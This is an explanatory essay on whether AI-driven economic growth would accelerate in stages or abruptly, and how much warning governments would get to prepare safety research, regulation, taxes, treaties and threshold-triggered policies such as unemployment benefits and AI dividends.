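Whether growth accelerates in stages or abruptly affects how much governments could learn before the most powerful AI arrives, but forecasts and bond yields don't show which will happen. If growth accelerated in stages, the world would already have changed a great deal by the time these systems arrived, and people would probably be alarmed. Governments would have roughly today's laws, taxes and treaties to deal with the same systems if the acceleration were abrupt.

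The AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra thinks this question lies behind much of the disagreement about the danger from AI. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, yet are not very worried, think AI will take a long time to transform the physical world. She imagines AI automating all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines also do the physical work of making chips and other equipment, so signs of change appear before AI can fully automate science.

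### What governments could do with the extra stages

**Safety research.** In a staged acceleration, researchers could study powerful systems in everyday use and learn from their failures. *Continuous doesn't mean slow* adds that very competent AI could help with safety research if the last step to AI that makes human workers obsolete is slow. In an abrupt acceleration, researchers would have to develop their methods on much weaker systems and hope they still worked on the powerful ones.

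**Regulation.** If growth accelerated in stages, regulators could correct rules that turned out badly, but people might still not agree that rules were needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a "boiling the frog" problem, in which each advance is too modest to convince everyone that something serious is happening. By the later stages, the companies that regulators wanted to restrain would also be much richer. If growth accelerated abruptly, the rules that mattered would be those that legislators had passed while growth still looked normal.

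**Taxation.** Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) points out that the United States taxes labour much more heavily than capital, so it would collect a smaller share of national income if AI moved income from workers to owners. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. If labour earns 60% of an economy of 100, revenue is 24. If output doubles while labour's share falls to 30%, revenue rises to 39, but that is only 19.5% of the economy. If this change took several years, the government could notice and shift taxes towards capital, but if it took one budget year, many people might need support before the new revenue arrived.

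**International agreements.** MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals have the most reason to share power while neither knows who will win. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but it will no longer want that deal once it knows it will win. A staged acceleration might reveal the likely winner early. An abrupt one would keep the winner unknown for longer, though fewer governments would see any reason to negotiate. It would also raise the stakes, because a six-month lead in AI could, as Cotra notes, put a country centuries ahead in weapons technology.

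### How much warning would governments get?

Suppose governments start preparing when world growth reaches 5% a year. In logarithmic terms, the growth rate must then rise about fourteenfold, from 0.049 to 0.693, before output doubles in a single year. This means the growth rate has to double about 3.8 times. The table shows two paths, counting years from the start of the year in which growth is 5%.

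| | Growth rate doubles every three years | Growth rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth reaches 10% | year 3 | year 1 |
| Growth reaches 22% | year 6 | year 2 |
| Growth reaches 48% | year 9 | year 3 |
| First one-year doubling begins | year 11.5 | year 3.8 |
| Output by then (start = 1) | 12 | 1.9 |
| Time left when the 5% figure comes out | 10.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Christiano's test | passes | fails |

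The time left is shorter because no one can measure growth in the 5% year until it ends, and reasonably complete figures for world output take about four more months.

One year of 5% growth would not convince many people that a lasting acceleration had begun, because world growth has passed 5% before. By the IMF's measure, it did so in the boom before the 2008 financial crisis and again in 2021, as economies recovered from the pandemic. If governments waited for a second year of figures, they would have about nine years to act on the slower path and eighteen months on the faster one.

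Major laws often take longer than that. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it, and many of its rules were set to apply later. The EU's data protection regulation took more than six years from proposal to application. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, more than eight years after the UN General Assembly called for such an agreement. The slower path would leave enough time for any of these, though only just enough for the treaty, while the faster path would be too short for all of them.

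Legislators can move much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion roughly a week after senators introduced it. Much of that money went through existing systems, but according to Anthropic, many states still took months to carry out emergency extensions of unemployment insurance and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

AI could help officials draft laws, but some delays don't depend on drafting speed. American regulators must give at least fifteen days' notice of an advisory committee meeting, a rule that may have delayed the first Covid vaccines. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast while people still think and act at their usual speed. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

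The deadline in all these figures is the first one-year doubling. If people could lose control of events earlier, as Kokotajlo fears, governments would have less time on either path.

### Why stages do not mean more time overall

A more gradual acceleration requires large effects to begin sooner for any given arrival date. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2035. On the slower path, the first signal, a year of 5% growth, would have had to start in mid-2023. World growth was only about 3% then, so that path can no longer reach a one-year doubling by 2035. On the faster path, growth need not reach 5% until 2031, so warning time would not start until then.

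The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual* argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, AGI arrives sooner in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI speeds up research, attracts investment and frees people from other jobs to work on AI, whereas it does little of this in a sudden takeoff.

Suppose AGI requires as much research as people alone could do in twenty years. If weaker AI doesn't help, reaching AGI takes twenty years. If weaker AI doubles the pace of research after the first ten years' worth, and doubles it again for the last five years' worth, reaching AGI takes 10 + 2.5 + 1.25 years, or a little under fourteen.

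Davidson's model has this effect too. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, developers would cross that gap in four years. If weaker AI helped raise that growth to thirtyfold a year, they would cross it in 2.7 years.

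Commenters on the post tested the argument in several ways:

- **Which date is the same in both worlds?** The example assumes that both would reach AGI at the same time without help from AI. One commenter instead assumed that a system halfway to AGI arrives on the same date in both. If AGI follows immediately in the sudden takeoff but needs more research in the gradual one, the gradual takeoff ends later.
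- **Could a gradual takeoff finish by tomorrow?** Stefan Schubert pointed out that AGI could arrive tomorrow only if takeoff were sudden, so the shortest timelines of all are sudden. The reply was that AGI must be easier to build in that world, so the comparison does not hold difficulty fixed.
- **Would more resources help?** If AI companies already had all the money and staff they could use, the extra investment in a gradual takeoff would not bring AGI any closer.
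- **Would output show the progress?** If better models came out every few months, developers might not bother to turn the current ones into products. AI research could then accelerate gradually while its economic effects arrived abruptly.

The second objection does not defeat the argument, and the third, if correct, would rule out only part of the speedup, because weaker AI could still do research itself. The first objection is stronger because nobody knows how difficult AGI is to build. Cotra notes that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later date for fully automated science. This and the post can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

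Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it arrives in 5 years with a sudden takeoff and 4 with a gradual one. If it is hard, it arrives in 30 years with a sudden takeoff and 20 with a gradual one. AGI arrives sooner with a gradual takeoff in both cases because useful weaker systems speed up its development. But easy AGI could arrive before those systems had spread, so suppose four-fifths of the easy cases are sudden and four-fifths of the hard cases are gradual. The average wait is then 10 years for a sudden takeoff and about 17 for a gradual one. Someone who learned only that takeoff would be gradual should therefore expect AGI later.

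### Could policy make the acceleration more gradual?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow the most rapid period of AI progress. A leading country could build a large enough lead to slow down safely. Governments could require companies to test new systems for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, though countries without such rules might gain an advantage unless most countries agreed to adopt them. Or developers could start the acceleration earlier. For example, if software can improve only a thousandfold before it needs more computing power, and developers have already improved it a hundredfold when AI takes over the research, only a tenfold improvement remains for the fastest period.

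Another reason to prefer an early start, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, is that coordination is easier while only a handful of companies lead the field. But in the simple model of *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, although early takeoffs can be more gradual, bringing takeoff forward by investing more probably makes it faster. Investment can use up one kind of unused potential, such as better algorithms, only by increasing another. With so little evidence on either side, hurrying would leave less time to prepare and might not make takeoff more gradual.

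### Acting before any signal

Some measures work only if they start early. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans that would eventually include shares in AI companies. It says the accounts must begin before disruption is visible because they need time to grow. At a 7% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $1,970 in ten years but only about $1,145 in two. Anthropic acknowledges that such accounts could not make up for near-term job losses.

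MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if policymakers wait until they are certain of an acceleration, it will be too late to prepare, a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". Much of what they recommend would cost little if no acceleration came, such as letting officials use advanced AI and training them to do so. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm in an abrupt takeoff is worth taking if the chance of such a takeoff is above 5%. They would postpone work that AI may soon do far better, such as searching for new drugs by hand.

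This reasoning is weaker for expensive measures. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes a proposal for the American government to take half of the shares in every company with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million. A public fund would hold the shares and pay Americans a 5% dividend each year. The public would own part of the industry before any boom, and an abrupt takeoff might make it impossible to acquire that stake later. But the plan could discourage investment if growth stayed at 3%.

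Early action also needs political support before most voters have seen much disruption. Brookings says AI's economic effects were barely on the American policy agenda until 2026. OpenAI's proposals include a national wealth fund and higher taxes on capital. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judges that many of the company's proposals would become viable only after disruption severe enough to reshape political coalitions.

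### Rules with thresholds

A government can also pass a law now that takes effect only if conditions change. Anthropic bases its recommendations mainly on the unemployment rate, with one set of policies for about 5%, another for about 10% and a third for rates above historical peaks. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes expanding support automatically when disruption exceeds "defined thresholds", but gives no numbers.

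The New York politician Alex Bores has proposed an "AI dividend". Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes it as payments that begin if AI displaces American workers on a large scale. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the dividend's triggers and argues that they would make the payments depend on economic conditions instead of political discretion. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would automatically expand unemployment insurance when layoffs rise sharply.

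| Proposal | Trigger | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second tier | Unemployment of about 10% | Longer unemployment benefits and rules on how fast firms displace workers |
| Anthropic, third tier | Unemployment above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps paid for by new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use |
| Bores's AI dividend | Sustained fall in labour force participation, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or fast productivity growth without matching job growth | Payments to Americans, training and public oversight of AI |
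| OpenAI | Not specified | Cash, training and wage insurance |
| Third Way | Sharp rise in layoffs | Expanded unemployment benefits |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI does half of the work of machine-learning researchers | Agreement that an intelligence explosion has begun |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | The space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's | Limits on claiming resources in space |

Legislators may find such rules easier to accept because the rules take effect only if the threshold is reached. The rules also avoid the months or years of argument that would otherwise follow the signal.

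The choice of indicator matters a great deal, though. Experts forecast that rapid AI progress would lower labour force participation from 62% to 55%. Suppose that, of 100 adults, 59 have jobs and 3 are looking for one, so unemployment is 4.8%. If seven workers lose their jobs and stop looking, participation falls to 55% but unemployment rises only to 5.5%. If all seven keep looking, unemployment rises to 16%. The same job losses could therefore leave the country in Anthropic's first tier or take it well past the second. Anthropic recommends watching participation, wages and labour's share of income as well as unemployment.

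Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and nearly 15% in April 2020. A false alarm would do little harm if the rule only paid benefits, since people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need money too. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours relying on unemployment insurance partly because it responds to many kinds of shock and nobody yet knows how large AI's effects will be. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns against limiting help to workers in particular industries, as the now-defunct Trade Adjustment Assistance program did. But a rule that slowed the use of AI would need better evidence that AI was causing the unemployment.

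Thresholds can also be reached too late. Anthropic notes that existing triggers for extended unemployment benefits often respond late and unevenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of jobs lost to automation disappear in the first year of a recession. Unemployment could therefore look normal for years and then pass several thresholds almost at once.

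None of these proposals uses growth in total output as its trigger. A growth threshold of 10% would cause fewer false alarms than one of 5%, but governments would lose the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 10%. On the faster path in the warning-time example, they would have about eighteen months left when the figures came out, instead of two and a half years. A threshold for AI research could give earlier warning, especially if software improved long before the rest of the economy, but researchers would have to agree on what counts as half of their work.

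### Waiting for output data

Most economists in the growth surveys expect no takeoff within the next few decades. If they are right, a government that waits avoids passing laws it doesn't need. Waiting also lets legislators see which problems arise. Laws written for mass unemployment would help little if AI raised wages but made cyberattacks far more common. Severe disruption might also create the political support that ambitious laws lack today.

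Bores, by contrast, thinks the political opportunity to pass such laws will disappear once many people have lost their jobs and wealth has become concentrated. In a similar argument about power, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people who stand to gain a great deal from AI will resist limits more strongly as their prospects improve.

The case for waiting depends mainly on the policy. Congress could increase unemployment benefits within weeks of a bad report if the states had already replaced the outdated systems that failed during the pandemic. New taxes on capital would take longer, but a government might still enact them in time on the slower path. Limits on military AI would require rival countries to agree on terms and ways to check compliance. If the growth rate doubled every year, they would have about two and a half years to reach agreement after the first 5% figure. If the change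 were more abrupt, they might get no warning from output data.
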